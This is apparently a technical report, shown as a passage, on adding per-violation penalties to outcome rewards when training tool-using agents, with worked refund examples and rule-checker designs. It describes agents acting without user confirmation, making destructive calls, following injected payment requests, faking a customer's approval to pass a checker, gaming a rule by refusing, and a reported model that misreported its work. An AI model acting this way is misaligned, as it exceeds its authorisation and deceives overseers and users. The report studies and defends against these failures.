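# Penalising Rule Violations Along the Way in Reinforcement Learning with Verified Outcomes

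## Why rewarding success alone does not teach an agent to keep the rules

A tool-using agent is a language model that can act on other software by writing tool calls, which are short structured requests such as "look up order 4417". A surrounding program runs each call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Companies use these agents to change bookings, pay refunds, run commands on servers and repair code. They usually also give the agent written rules, such as "ask before moving a customer's money", "don't delete a database" and "don't phone anyone outside business hours".

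Developers often train these agents by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. If an agent can break a rule and still succeed, this training gives it no reason to follow the rule. Path penalties are one remedy. The developer keeps the reward for success and subtracts something for each violation that a separate program finds in the agent's tool calls.

### How the reward changes the model

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VERLTOOL*, a software framework for training tool-using agents, write it as a sequence:

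$$\tau = (a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_n)$$

Each $a$ is a stretch of text the model wrote, often ending in a tool call, and each $o$ is what the tool returned. If the agent is talking to a customer, the customer's replies also count as $o$'s, because the model did not write them.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a program that can check the result. The typical case in Jiang and colleagues is a question with a known answer, where the program gives a score of 1 if the model's answer matches and −1 if it doesn't. The training objective also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. For an agent, the program can check the state of the world after the attempt, for instance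 whether the correct order was refunded. The result of this check is the verified outcome, $u$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

A score alone does not fix how far to adjust the model, because a success on an easy task means less than a success on a hard one. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work on path penalties, handles this by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the group's average:

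$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread. Developers add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *ToolOPD* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical.

The advantage then sets the direction and size of the update. A positive advantage raises the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) that the model wrote in that attempt, and a negative advantage lowers it. GRPO also caps how much a single update can change any token's probability. The algorithm skips the tool results. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents for safe tool use, applies updates only to the plans, safety checks, tool calls, refusals and answers that the model produced,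 so that the model learns what to do rather than how to imitate its tools.

In the plain version of reinforcement learning with verified outcomes, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes good steps in failed attempts less likely and bad steps in successful attempts more likely. Over thousands of tasks, much of this error averages out, but only for steps that affect success.

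### Four attempts at one refund

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. It can look up an order, write to the customer and issue a refund. The shop's two rules require the agent to look up the order before it refunds anything and to get the customer's confirmation of the amount before each refund. A customer writes that one item in an order arrived broken. The success check reads the shop's database afterwards and returns $u = 1$ if the order shows a refund of exactly that item's price.

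The agent makes four attempts. Let $v$ be the number of violations, meaning tool calls that break a rule.

| Attempt | What the agent does | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the order, states the amount, gets a yes, issues the refund | 1 | 0 |
| B | Looks up the order and issues the correct refund without asking | 1 | 1 |
| C | Looks up the order, asks, gets a yes, then ends the conversation without issuing the refund | 0 | 0 |
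| D | Looks up the order, refunds the whole order without asking, then issues a second refund for the item, again without asking | 0 | 2 |

With the outcome as the only reward, the four scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +1, and C and D each get −1.

Training does not distinguish A from B, so the update reinforces B's unconfirmed refund exactly as strongly as A's confirmed one. Likewise, in the bottom half of the table, the update discourages C's question to the customer as strongly as it discourages D's two unauthorised refunds.

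Over many tasks, whether the agent learns to skip the confirmation depends on how skipping relates to success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a large group of attempts skip the confirmation and 80% of those succeed. Only 60% of the attempts that ask succeed, because some customers leave when the agent asks them a question. The average reward is then 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so attempts that skip get an average advantage of about +0.22 and attempts that ask get about −0.22. Training on success would teach this agent to stop asking, although nobody wanted that and the reward has no term for confirmation.

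If skipping and asking succeed equally often, the two averages are zero and training leaves the habit roughly unchanged. A rule is outcome-neutral if, as here, breaking it does not change whether the task counts as solved. The outcome reward discourages a breach on its own only when the breach tends to ruin the result, for example when the agent refunds an order it never looked up and gets the amount wrong.

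Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, argue that the first of these situations is common in real deployments. Their motivating example is an agent that makes phone calls for people, such as calling a bank to settle a billing dispute. The agent can get further by calling someone who has declined contact, calling outside business hours or skipping a bank's authentication steps. Li and Shi say such shortcuts often raise the apparent success rate, so an outcome reward encourages them. The phone-call example is based more on experience than on measurement, so how often this holds is still an empirical question.

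More training on the same reward doesn't help either. Once an agent succeeds at every attempt at a task, all the rewards equal the mean and every advantage is zero. The algorithm then changes nothing, even if every attempt skipped the confirmation. The same happens when a task is so hard that every attempt fails, which is why Li and Shi call outcome-only training blind at both extremes of the success rate.

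### How often agents break rules

Four public benchmarks recur in this field. τ-bench gives an agent the tools and written policy of an airline or a shop, has a second language model play the customer, and compares the company's final database with the expected one. Its successor, τ²-bench, keeps this design but adds a telecoms company and lets the simulated customer use some tools too. AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a bill or an email. It checks the final state of a simulated bank, chat, travel or office system to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. In TerminalBench, the agent runs shell commands in an isolated container, and tests check whether the container ends up in the required state.

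Success in all of these depends mainly on the final state the agent produces. For example, the database ends up the same whether the agent issues a refund with or without permission.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how much rule-breaking this can hide. Their main subject is a runtime blocker, which refuses forbidden calls while the agent works, but they first recorded what the agent did without it. The agent, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters called gemma-4-26B-A4B, attempted each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench five times, with the airline's policy in its instructions. Yu and colleagues then replayed the transcripts against 16 hand-written rules, each taken from a clause of that policy. They counted only calls that changed something, such as booking or cancelling, because harmless look-ups would have diluted the rate.

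Of 353 state-changing calls in the airline tasks, 234 (66.3%) broke at least one encoded clause. The most common failure was making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, so the rate depends a good deal on what counts as confirmation. The 66.3% figure uses a strict reading, in which every change needs its own "yes". On a looser reading, one "yes" covers a whole batch of changes that the agent has announced, and the rate drops to 36.8%. Shop tasks produced fewer violations, 30.8% of 611 calls on the strict reading and 13.6% on the looser one. A second, larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse on the airline tasks, with 86.9% of 413 calls in violation on the strict reading. Neither the larger model nor the looser reading eliminates the violations, but "more than a third of state-changing calls" is a safer summary of the first airline result than "two thirds".

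Most of those violations would not have earned a reward. The agent succeeded in only 39.2% of its airline runs, and a forbidden cancellation there usually corrupts the final database, so the run already fails the success check. The violations that matter for training are those in successful runs, like attempt B. Yu and colleagues found 17 such runs among the 98 airline successes and 52 among the 239 shop successes, again on the strict reading. An outcome reward would have given each of these runs full reward. On the looser reading, most of the 52 no longer count as violations, since they were second changes made on a single "yes".

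These agents were also off-the-shelf models that Yu and colleagues had not trained on these tasks with an outcome-only reward. The counts therefore show how much rule-breaking would earn such a reward, but not how training on it would change the agent. Li and Shi did train agents on the outcome alone, using a set of simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The agents learned to solve the tasks but broke outcome-neutral rules in nearly every attempt. These were simple rules, such as reading a file before changing it or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. On TerminalBench, Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and counted destructive commands such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. Over five training runs, the outcome-only version averaged 3.71 violations per attempt.

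That last number is seriously limited because the model solved only about 12% of the TerminalBench tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much of the damage came from shortcuts and how much from incompetence. The simulated tasks are better evidence that an agent can learn to do its job well while still breaking rules, but Li and Shi designed both the tasks and the rules.

### A case from a frontier laboratory

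Larger models have related problems. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do more complex work with less human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had or had not done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

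Before this shortfall, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It then held back the 6.1 update and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November 2026, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model and its smaller counterpart performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

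The press accounts do not explain how OpenAI rewarded any of these models in training. The case is an example of the failure in frontier models, but it is not evidence for or against path penalties, and it does not show whether OpenAI used them.

### The penalty in one formula

The simplest repair is to make the reward depend on the violations as well as the outcome:

$$r = u - \lambda v$$

The weight $\lambda$ (lambda) is the price of one violation, on a scale where a success is worth 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula is the outcome reward again. At $\lambda = 0.5$, two violations cancel a success, and the four refund attempts come out like this:

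| Attempt | Reward, outcome only | Advantage | Reward, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.18 |
| B | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.51 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.52 |

The penalty breaks the ties between A and B and between C and D. B's advantage is still positive, because B succeeded and the penalty applies to the attempt as a whole. In this group, the update therefore still makes the unconfirmed refund more likely, but by less than before. C's advantage has moved most of the way to zero, so the update now only slightly discourages keeping the rules and achieving nothing.

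Several 2026 papers use rewards with this additive form, but they penalise different things. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims, combines a reward for the right answer with a penalty for tool calls that are malformed or fail to run. This penalises errors of execution, but an agent can commit a serious breach with a well-formed call. *ReGRPO* (2026) adds a success term to a verifier's score and subtracts a weighted cost.

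Li and Shi come closest to the formula. They keep the outcome reward and add a penalty of $-\lambda$ for each violation that a deterministic rule engine finds. They apply each penalty to the tokens of the call that broke the rule, rather than subtracting it from the attempt's total. They also normalise the penalties separately from the outcome before combining the two, so that the reward for success does not obscure the penalties for a few scattered violations.

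## Choosing which rules to penalise

A company's written policy for its agent mixes different kinds of instructions. The refund shop's policy might tell the agent to confirm the amount before each refund, be polite, settle complaints quickly and never refund more than the customer paid. The violation count $v$ covers only the rules that a developer decides to check, and penalising violations of some of these instructions would be useless or harmful.

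### Three tests for a rule

A rule can be penalised only if a program can recognise when an action breaks it. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a study of runtime blockers for airline agents, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ask for tool calls with machine-readable arguments and for rules that a program can decide from those arguments and the current database. "Be polite" fails this test, but "No refund without a yes from the customer" passes if the program can also read the customer's replies.

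A program can check only part of some instructions. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to list the details of a change and then get a yes from the customer. The checker that Yu and colleagues wrote checks only for the yes, because they considered the listing impossible to check by program. A penalty based on that checker would push the agent to get a yes, but not to tell customers what they are agreeing to.

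The penalty should also be for something the agent did. Li and Shi put this as "penalize commission, never omission". If a developer subtracts points for every step that makes no progress, the agent can most easily avoid the penalty by taking no steps. Developers can rewrite many duties as limits on an action, so that "always confirm the amount" becomes "no refund call without an earlier yes". "Settle complaints quickly" doesn't forbid any particular call, so it belongs with the outcome reward.

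Finally, a penalty adds little if something else already enforces the rule. If the refund tool rejects any amount above the order total, a forbidden call returns an error and changes nothing. Reddy and colleagues found that their blockers added little in a retail domain whose tools work this way. But tools may enforce only some of the rules. Retail tools check that an order is still pending, but not that the customer agreed to the change. Yu and colleagues' blocker refused 208 retail calls, 84% of them for missing confirmations.

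The success check can also enforce rules. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tests with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. An operator watching for errors would miss these failures, but the benchmark's success check caught them. They are a good reason to install a blocker but a weaker reason to add a penalty, because these runs already earn no outcome reward.

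### What a breach does to the outcome

Rules that pass the first two tests still differ in how they relate to success, and this determines what a penalty can teach.

Outcome-neutral rules, such as the shop's confirmation rule, are the main use for a path penalty, because the outcome reward cannot teach them.

Looking up the order first helps the task succeed, so the agent eventually learns this rule from the outcome reward. A penalty can still speed up learning when every attempt in a group fails and the outcome gives no signal. Li and Shi tested this on chains of file operations. They penalised calls such as overwriting a file the agent had never read, and gave credit when the agent met the requirement. Adding these penalties and credits to the outcome reward cut the share of training iterations that produced no useful update from 65% to 8%.

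Other rules, such as "refund the item this customer is complaining about", require knowing what the user wants. A program can check this rule only if someone has already written down the right item for this customer.

Li and Shi compared rules of these sorts on customer-service tasks modelled on τ-bench's airline. They trained Qwen3-4B for 20 iterations with the outcome reward alone and with three sets of rules added to it:

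- Generic ordering rules, such as reading before writing or confirming before a call, came from outside the airline's policy. The agent stopped making the risky calls within a handful of iterations, and its reward collapsed.
- Procedural rules taken from the policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause a collapse.
- Semantic rules, also taken from the policy, forbade calls such as modifying a basic-economy booking or charging a payment method missing from the customer's profile. They did not cause a collapse either.

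None of the three beat the outcome reward on average. Outcome-only training raised the reward from 0.09 to 0.50, while training with the semantic rules raised it from 0.10 to 0.35, although its best iterations came close to the outcome-only peak. (A version in which the model judged its own conduct fell to zero.)

This result seems to contradict the same paper's advice to penalise outcome-neutral rules, because "confirm before calling" is nearly outcome-neutral and it did the most damage. The setting probably explains much of this, since the agent rarely succeeded at first and so had little success to lose by avoiding the risky calls. In the simulated tasks where penalties on outcome-neutral rules worked, Li and Shi also gave credit for compliance and showed the agent a few scripted examples of it. The choice of rules may also not be the only cause of the difference between the rule sets,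 because Li and Shi describe fading the rule signal out early for the policy-derived rules but not for the generic ones.

The airline experiment also measured reward rather than violations, so it is evidence only that these rules did not help the agent solve more tasks. A developer might accept a somewhat lower success rate for an agent that asks before it acts, but the experiment doesn't show whether the rules would have produced that behaviour.

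### Why a rule cannot supply the user's intent

Li and Shi attribute the remaining difficulty of the airline tasks to identifying the customer's intent. The semantic rules exclude changes that are forbidden for everyone, but the policy may still allow the agent to cancel a booking, move it to Tuesday or add a bag, and the agent must work out which change this customer wants. A rule that excluded every wrong change would have to specify the right one, which the success check already does through the expected database.

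The reward formula gives the same answer. Suppose a developer writes the rule anyway, so that $v = 1$ whenever the final refund is not the one the customer wanted and $v = 0$ otherwise. Then $v = 1 - u$, and the reward becomes

$$r = u - \lambda(1 - u) = (1 + \lambda)u - \lambda$$

Penalising the extra rule has multiplied every reward in the group by the same number and shifted it by the same amount. GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The advantages are therefore the same as under the outcome reward, and the agent learns nothing from the extra rule.

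### Testing whether success already implies compliance

A developer can find out before training how often the outcome reward would pay for a breach. The test is to run the agent on the training tasks, keep the successful runs, replay the rule checker over them and calculate

$$\text{share of successes with a violation} = \frac{\text{runs with } u = 1 \text{ and } v > 0}{\text{runs with } u = 1}$$

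*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports such counts. In this sequel to the work of Yu and colleagues, agents train on their own recorded runs, which a rule checker has sorted. The table shows its counts alongside those from the earlier work.

| Source | Setting | Successful runs | With a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | τ² airline, blocker on | 152 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Yu | τ² airline, blocker off | 189 | 10 | 5.3% |
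| Yu and colleagues | τ² airline, gemma-4-26B, no blocker | 98 | 17 | 17.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | τ² airline, Llama-3.3-70B, no blocker | 57 | 11 | 19.3% |
| Yu | AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B, no blocker | 570 | 71 | 12.5% |

The third and fourth rows suggest that a penalty could be useful on airline tasks. The first two rows, from the same benchmark, give less reason to add one, since 95–99% of successes there were clean.

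Part of the difference comes from the blocker, which rejects most forbidden calls before they can appear in a successful run. Training probably explains some of the rest. The 17 violating runs came from an off-the-shelf model, whereas Yu's airline models learned from examples already filtered for compliance. The share also depends on how many changes an agent makes. One of Yu's trained models made no state-changing calls and still passed 31.7% of its airline runs, because some tasks require the agent to leave the database unchanged. Such runs have no chance to break the rules on state-changing calls, so they lower the share of successes that contain a violation. A developer should therefore also calculate the share among successes that contain at least one call the rule governs.

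The count also depends on how strictly the confirmation rule is read. The strict reading gives the 17 violating runs. The looser reading gives about 9, based on the figures Yu and colleagues report for runs that both passed and complied. Llama's count is 11 on either reading.

AgentDojo gives a clearer case for a penalty because its success check covers only the user's task. An agent can pay the bill its user asked about, then follow an injected request to pay an attacker, and still score $u = 1$. Of the 71 violating successes, 41 were in the simulated bank. But in 26 of the 71, the checker wrongly flagged a call the user had requested. Excluding those leaves 45 of 570, or about 8%. These false positives are a reason to read the violating successes before trusting the total.

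A much wider definition gives much larger numbers. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 judge successful τ-bench runs by three large models. They counted a success as corrupt if the agent broke policy, misstated it, misreported data, claimed actions it had not taken, ignored the user's preferences or left a question unanswered. By this definition, 27% of GPT-5's own successes were corrupt, as were up to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. Cao et al. checked all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. Only 24–35% of the errors in those runs, depending on the model, were actions that broke policy. Most of the others were in what the agent said, and a penalty on tool calls would largely miss them.

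The test works best when applied to each rule separately, because a total can mix rules that the success check mostly enforces, such as the limits on cancellations, with rules it often fails to enforce, such as confirmation. Small samples can also mislead, since the true violation rate could be about 3% even if 100 independent successes contain no violation. Repeated attempts at the same task do not count as independent.

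When the share is near zero, the checker's verdicts are still useful in failed runs, where, as Yu points out, a penalty can separate a harmless failure from a damaging one. Training on failed runs is riskier, though. The airline model that stopped making changes had learned from runs of this kind, and the tasks required many of the calls that were penalised.

### Deciding between a penalty and a blocker

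The evidence supports the following order of questions for each rule.

1. **Can a program decide it without knowing what this user wants?** If not, leave the rule to the outcome check, or to people reading transcripts if the outcome check cannot see it either.
2. **Do the tools already refuse the forbidden call?** If so, a blocker would duplicate them and a penalty would add little.
3. **Do successful runs break the rule?** If they almost never do, leave it to the outcome check. The exception is a rare breach that would do serious damage, such as deleting a customer database. Block that one at runtime, because a penalty cannot teach much about a call the agent hardly ever tries in training.
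4. **Does the agent make the guarded call in both permitted and forbidden situations?** If the training runs contain only forbidden uses, a penalty is likely to teach the agent to avoid the tool. In the simulated bank, Yu had no compliant example of the payment tool to train on, and permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Use a blocker until the data include permitted uses. Even then the agent may avoid the tool, as it did with a travel calendar tool that had 25 legitimate uses in the data.
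5. **How bad is a single breach?** If an occasional one is tolerable, a penalty alone may be enough. "Read a file before editing it" is an example, since wrongly refusing an edit could cost more than the breach. If one breach is costly, as with an unconfirmed refund, do both. Training reduces attempts without ending them: Yu's trained agent still tried a forbidden call in 8.8% of runs with the blocker on, compared with 39.2% before training.

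## Writing the rule checker

The rule checker is a program that reads a recorded trajectory from start to finish and lists every call that adds to $v$, along with the rule it broke. For the refund shop, a developer can build one from a table of rules, a store of facts and a short loop.

### A rule as a row in a table

Yu and colleagues write each rule as a tuple, meaning a record with a fixed set of fields:

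$$r = (\text{id}, \text{type}, \text{tools}, \text{predicate}, \text{clause})$$

The tools are the ones the rule guards, and the checker ignores the rule for all other calls. The predicate is a named yes-or-no condition, which a small piece of code evaluates from the call's arguments and the facts recorded so far. The clause is the policy sentence behind the rule, copied word for word so that anyone who disputes a verdict can trace it. Three of the shop's instructions look like this:

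| Id | Type | Tools | Predicate | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Precondition | refund | order_looked_up | "Look up the order before refunding anything." |
| R2 | Precondition | refund | customer_confirmed | "Get the customer's confirmation of the amount before each refund." |
| R3 | Forbidden | refund | amount_exceeds_payment | "Never refund more than the customer paid." |

A call breaks a forbidden rule if the predicate is true, and it breaks a precondition if the predicate is not true. This distinction matters when a fact is missing. Otherwise, a developer could turn one type into the other by negating the predicate.

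Suppose the agent refunds £50 on an order it never looked up. The checker has no record of what the customer paid, so it can't establish that £50 is too much, and the call passes R3, a forbidden rule. The same call violates R1, a precondition, because R1's predicate is not true without a record of a look-up. When facts are missing, a forbidden rule therefore tends to miss violations, while a precondition tends to report violations that may not have happened. Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation for this reason.

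That preference suits a runtime blocker, where wrongly refusing a call usually does less damage than allowing a harmful one. In training, both errors are a problem. If the checker misses a violation, the agent keeps its full reward despite the breach, and if it reports a false one, the agent learns to avoid a legitimate call. The shop's rules partly solve this by overlapping. Whenever the payment record needed for R3 is missing because the agent skipped the look-up, the call already breaks R1. It makes sense to pair any forbidden rule that depends on a looked-up fact with a precondition that requires the look-up.

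### What counts as a fact

The fact store is the checker's record of what has happened so far. In Yu and colleagues' design, facts enter it from the fields of real tool results and from the user's messages. Nothing the agent writes can add a fact, so if the agent states that the customer has approved a refund, the store does not change.

Yu and colleagues exclude the agent's claims as a defence against prompt injection, because an attacker can plant the sentence "the user has approved this transfer" in a document and the agent may repeat it. Training is another reason to exclude them, because an agent could otherwise satisfy R2 by writing "the customer has confirmed" instead of asking the customer. Writing this is quicker and avoids the chance that the customer refuses, so reinforcement learning would favour it once the agent happened to try it.

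A store also has to record each fact's provenance, or where it came from. In the version Yu uses for training, the program rebuilds the store before each call and keeps the user's text separate from text in tool results. An account number can therefore justify a payment if the user typed it, but not if it came from a bill the agent opened. A payee also counts as known if it appeared in the sender or recipient field of a returned account record.

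This treats the structured fields as fully trustworthy. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could send the customer a small unsolicited payment, appear in the transaction history as its sender, and so become a known payee. The attacks in AgentDojo edit the text of existing records and can't create new ones, so the benchmark results don't measure this risk.

#### How long a confirmation lasts

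Yu and colleagues interpret the confirmation rule strictly, so that one write (a call that changes something) uses up the customer's confirmation even if the write fails. In one of their airline transcripts, the customer agreed to a booking, the first booking call failed on a data-format error, and the agent immediately tried again. The blocker refused the second call because the customer had not confirmed again. Yu and colleagues defend this because an agent retrying on its own can depart from what the customer approved.

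#### Where predicates go wrong

Names like customer_confirmed make predicates sound more precise than they are. For AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues wrote a predicate called action_requested_by_user. For most writes other than payments, it looks for a verb such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages, or for an instruction to act on a document. It therefore shows that the user asked for some change, but not which change.

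In the simulated travel office, this predicate wrongly allowed some calls and wrongly blocked others. Because one user had asked the agent to send an email, the checker allowed a calendar event that an attacker had planted. In an attack-free run, a user asked the agent to "add an event", and the checker refused the call because "add" was not on its list of verbs.

The shop's customer_confirmed needs similar care. A simple version is true if the customer's latest message agrees to the refund and the agent has not called the refund tool since. The developer has to decide what counts as agreeing, because a reply such as "Yes, but only if you refund the postage too" starts with "yes" but adds a condition.

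### One refund, call by call

The loop that applies the rules is short:

```
facts = empty
for each event in the trajectory:
    if the customer wrote something:
        update facts from the message
    if the agent called a tool:
        for each rule that guards this tool:
            answer = predicate(arguments, facts)
            if the rule is forbidden and answer is true,
            or it is a precondition and answer is not true:
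                record this call and this rule
        if the tool changes something:
            mark the confirmation as used
        update facts from the tool's result
    skip everything else the agent wrote
```

Suppose a customer ordered a mug for £12 and a teapot for £28, and the mug arrived broken. The table shows one attempt at the refund.

| Step | Event | Change to the fact store | Verdict |
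|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports the broken mug in order 4417 | Adds the complaint | No call to check |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order | Adds the look-up, both prices and the £40 payment | No rule guards this tool |
| 3 | The agent offers a £12 refund and asks whether to go ahead | None | No call to check |
| 4 | The customer agrees | Adds one unused confirmation | No call to check |
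| 5 | The agent calls the refund tool for £12, and the payment service times out | Marks the confirmation as used | Keeps R1, R2 and R3 |
| 6 | The agent writes that the customer has already approved this refund | None | No call to check |
| 7 | The agent calls the refund tool for £12 again, and the payment goes through | Adds the £12 refund | Breaks R2 |

The database ends up with the right refund, so $u = 1$ and $v = 1$.

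The checker penalises step 7 because a timeout doesn't prove the first payment failed, so the retry might refund the customer twice. Many people would still call the step harmless, and a developer who finds the penalty too strict can change one line so that only a successful write uses up the confirmation. The developer should decide this before training, because the agent will learn whichever version the program contains.

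The checker evaluates each call using only the facts available when the agent made it, so a confirmation that arrives after a refund does not make the refund valid. A call that breaks several rules adds only 1 to $v$, so refunding an order without looking it up or asking for confirmation counts as one violation even though it breaks both R1 and R2. Yu counts violations this way, replaying the recorded run and counting the calls that the runtime blocker would have refused.

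The same code can work as a blocker if it runs before each call and returns either "allow" or the rule that forbids the call. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 replayed calls, which is fast enough to check every call in every training attempt.

### Rules about order and repetition

The predicate customer_confirmed checks the history for a yes from the customer with no refund since. If a policy has many such rules, coding each history check separately becomes tedious and error-prone. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) instead uses a formal language derived from linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Its trace is the ordered list of tool calls, each with its name, arguments, result and position.

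The language has the usual "and", "or" and "not", plus six operators about time. Below, φ and ψ stand for any conditions, and "from here" includes the current position.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G φ (globally) | φ is true at every position from here |
| F φ (finally) | φ is true at some position from here |
| X φ (next) | There is a next position, and φ is true there |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true at every position before that |
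| φ W ψ (weak until) | The same, except that ψ may never become true if φ stays true to the end |
| φ R ψ (release) | ψ stays true up to and including the first position where φ is true, or to the end if there is none |

R1 can be written as "(not refund) W look-up", which means the agent must not make a refund before looking up the order. Using U instead of W would also require the agent to look up the order at some point, so an agent that did nothing would break the rule. A path penalty should punish forbidden actions rather than missing ones, as Li and Shi advise, so W is the right choice here.

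Elkoussy and Perez illustrate the language with the rule that an agent must cite something after it searches:

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

Each search call must have a citation somewhere after it. One citation at the end can satisfy the rule for several earlier searches. If the agent cites first and then searches without citing again, it breaks the rule.

This reading holds only if "search" and "cite" describe the call at the current position. In the paper's formal definitions, the basic predicate Called(cite) is true if a citation occurs anywhere in the trace. Using that predicate in the formula would produce a weaker rule, because a citation made before the search would satisfy it. The language has separate predicates for order, such as Before and InOrder, and developers can also supply their own functions, which receive the current position. A short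 test with the calls in the wrong order would show which version a checker implements.

Another built-in predicate, CalledN, compares the number of calls to a tool with a limit, so "at most one refund" takes one line. WithinSteps requires one call to follow another within a set number of steps. But the trace contains only tool calls, so the refund shop would have to log the customer's replies as events before it could express R2 in this language.

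#### Rules about every item

Some rules apply to each item that turns up during a task, such as "inspect every returned item", and a developer can't list the items in advance. AgentLTL handles these rules with the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists", applied to values found in the trace. The program collects the items, makes a copy of the rule for each one and checks the copies separately. "For every" requires all the copies to be true, and "there exists" requires at least one.

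A "for every" rule is automatically true if the program finds no items to check. Elkoussy and Perez had this problem when they tested whether models' answers came from tool outputs. They asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories, and required every file path, identifier and number in the final answer to appear in some tool output. If a model declines to answer, its response contains none of these, so it passes.

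They then told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence and to refuse otherwise. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of answers that were correct and passed the rule rose from 0% to 3.4%, while the share that passed without being correct rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. Most of the additional passes were refusals. If a training penalty used this rule alone, a model could avoid it by refusing, so refusals would need separate treatment.

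#### Which rules a program can decide early

A blocker must detect a violation before the trajectory ends. It can only do this for rules that have what logicians call a bad prefix, a beginning that breaks the rule whatever follows. For example, once the agent has refunded an order it hasn't looked up, nothing it does later can satisfy the rule "No refund before a look-up". The rule "Every search must eventually be followed by a citation" has no bad prefix, because the next call could always be the citation. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run has finished.

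A path penalty can also wait until the end, but bad prefixes still matter because they let the checker identify the call that completed the breach and assign the penalty to it. If an agent searches and never cites, no particular call is at fault. A deadline, such as "cite within three steps", lets the program decide earlier, but the call on which the deadline expires may not be the cause of the breach.

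#### The compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez combine the verdicts into a single number, which they also use in their training reward. Each rule in a procedure, which they call a constraint, has a weight, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that the agent kept:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{weight of the broken constraints}}{\text{weight of all the constraints}}$$

Their benchmark weights the order of the whole sequence at 4, the order of a pair of calls and the number of calls at 3 each, the choice of tool at 2, arguments taken from the prompt at 1.5, and exact arguments at 1. Exact arguments get the lowest weight because a single early arithmetic error can make every later argument wrong.

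The next table gives four constraints example weights on this scale and applies them to the four refund attempts from the start of the report. In attempt A, the agent asked and refunded correctly. In B, it refunded correctly without asking. In C, it asked but never refunded, and in D, it made two refunds without asking.

| Constraint | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The look-up comes before the first refund | 3 | Kept | Kept | Broken | Kept |
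| Every refund follows its own yes | 3 | Kept | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| The agent calls the refund tool exactly once | 3 | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| One refund is for exactly the item's price | 1 | Kept | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| **Compliance score** | 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Attempt C breaks the first constraint because AgentLTL's Before predicate is false if either call is missing. Attempt C broke none of the shop's rules, but it scores lower than attempt D, which paid out twice without permission.

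The compliance score therefore measures something different from $v$. The benchmark's constraints come from a correct reference run, so they cover the steps needed to finish the task as well as the steps to avoid. The score also counts broken constraints rather than the calls that break them, so D would still score 0.4 if it had made ten unconfirmed refunds, while $v$ would have risen to 10. A developer who wants to add violations to a separate outcome reward should keep only the constraints that limit actions, and count the calls that break them.

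### From a policy document to rules

The refund shop's three rules take minutes to write by hand, but an airline's policy runs to several pages, and someone has to update the rules whenever it changes. Yu and colleagues built a compiler, NOMOS, that turns a policy document into rule tuples in four passes, only one of which uses a language model. The airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" goes through the four passes as follows.

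1. **Parse.** A program splits the document into clauses and notes which section each came from. This sentence becomes one clause.
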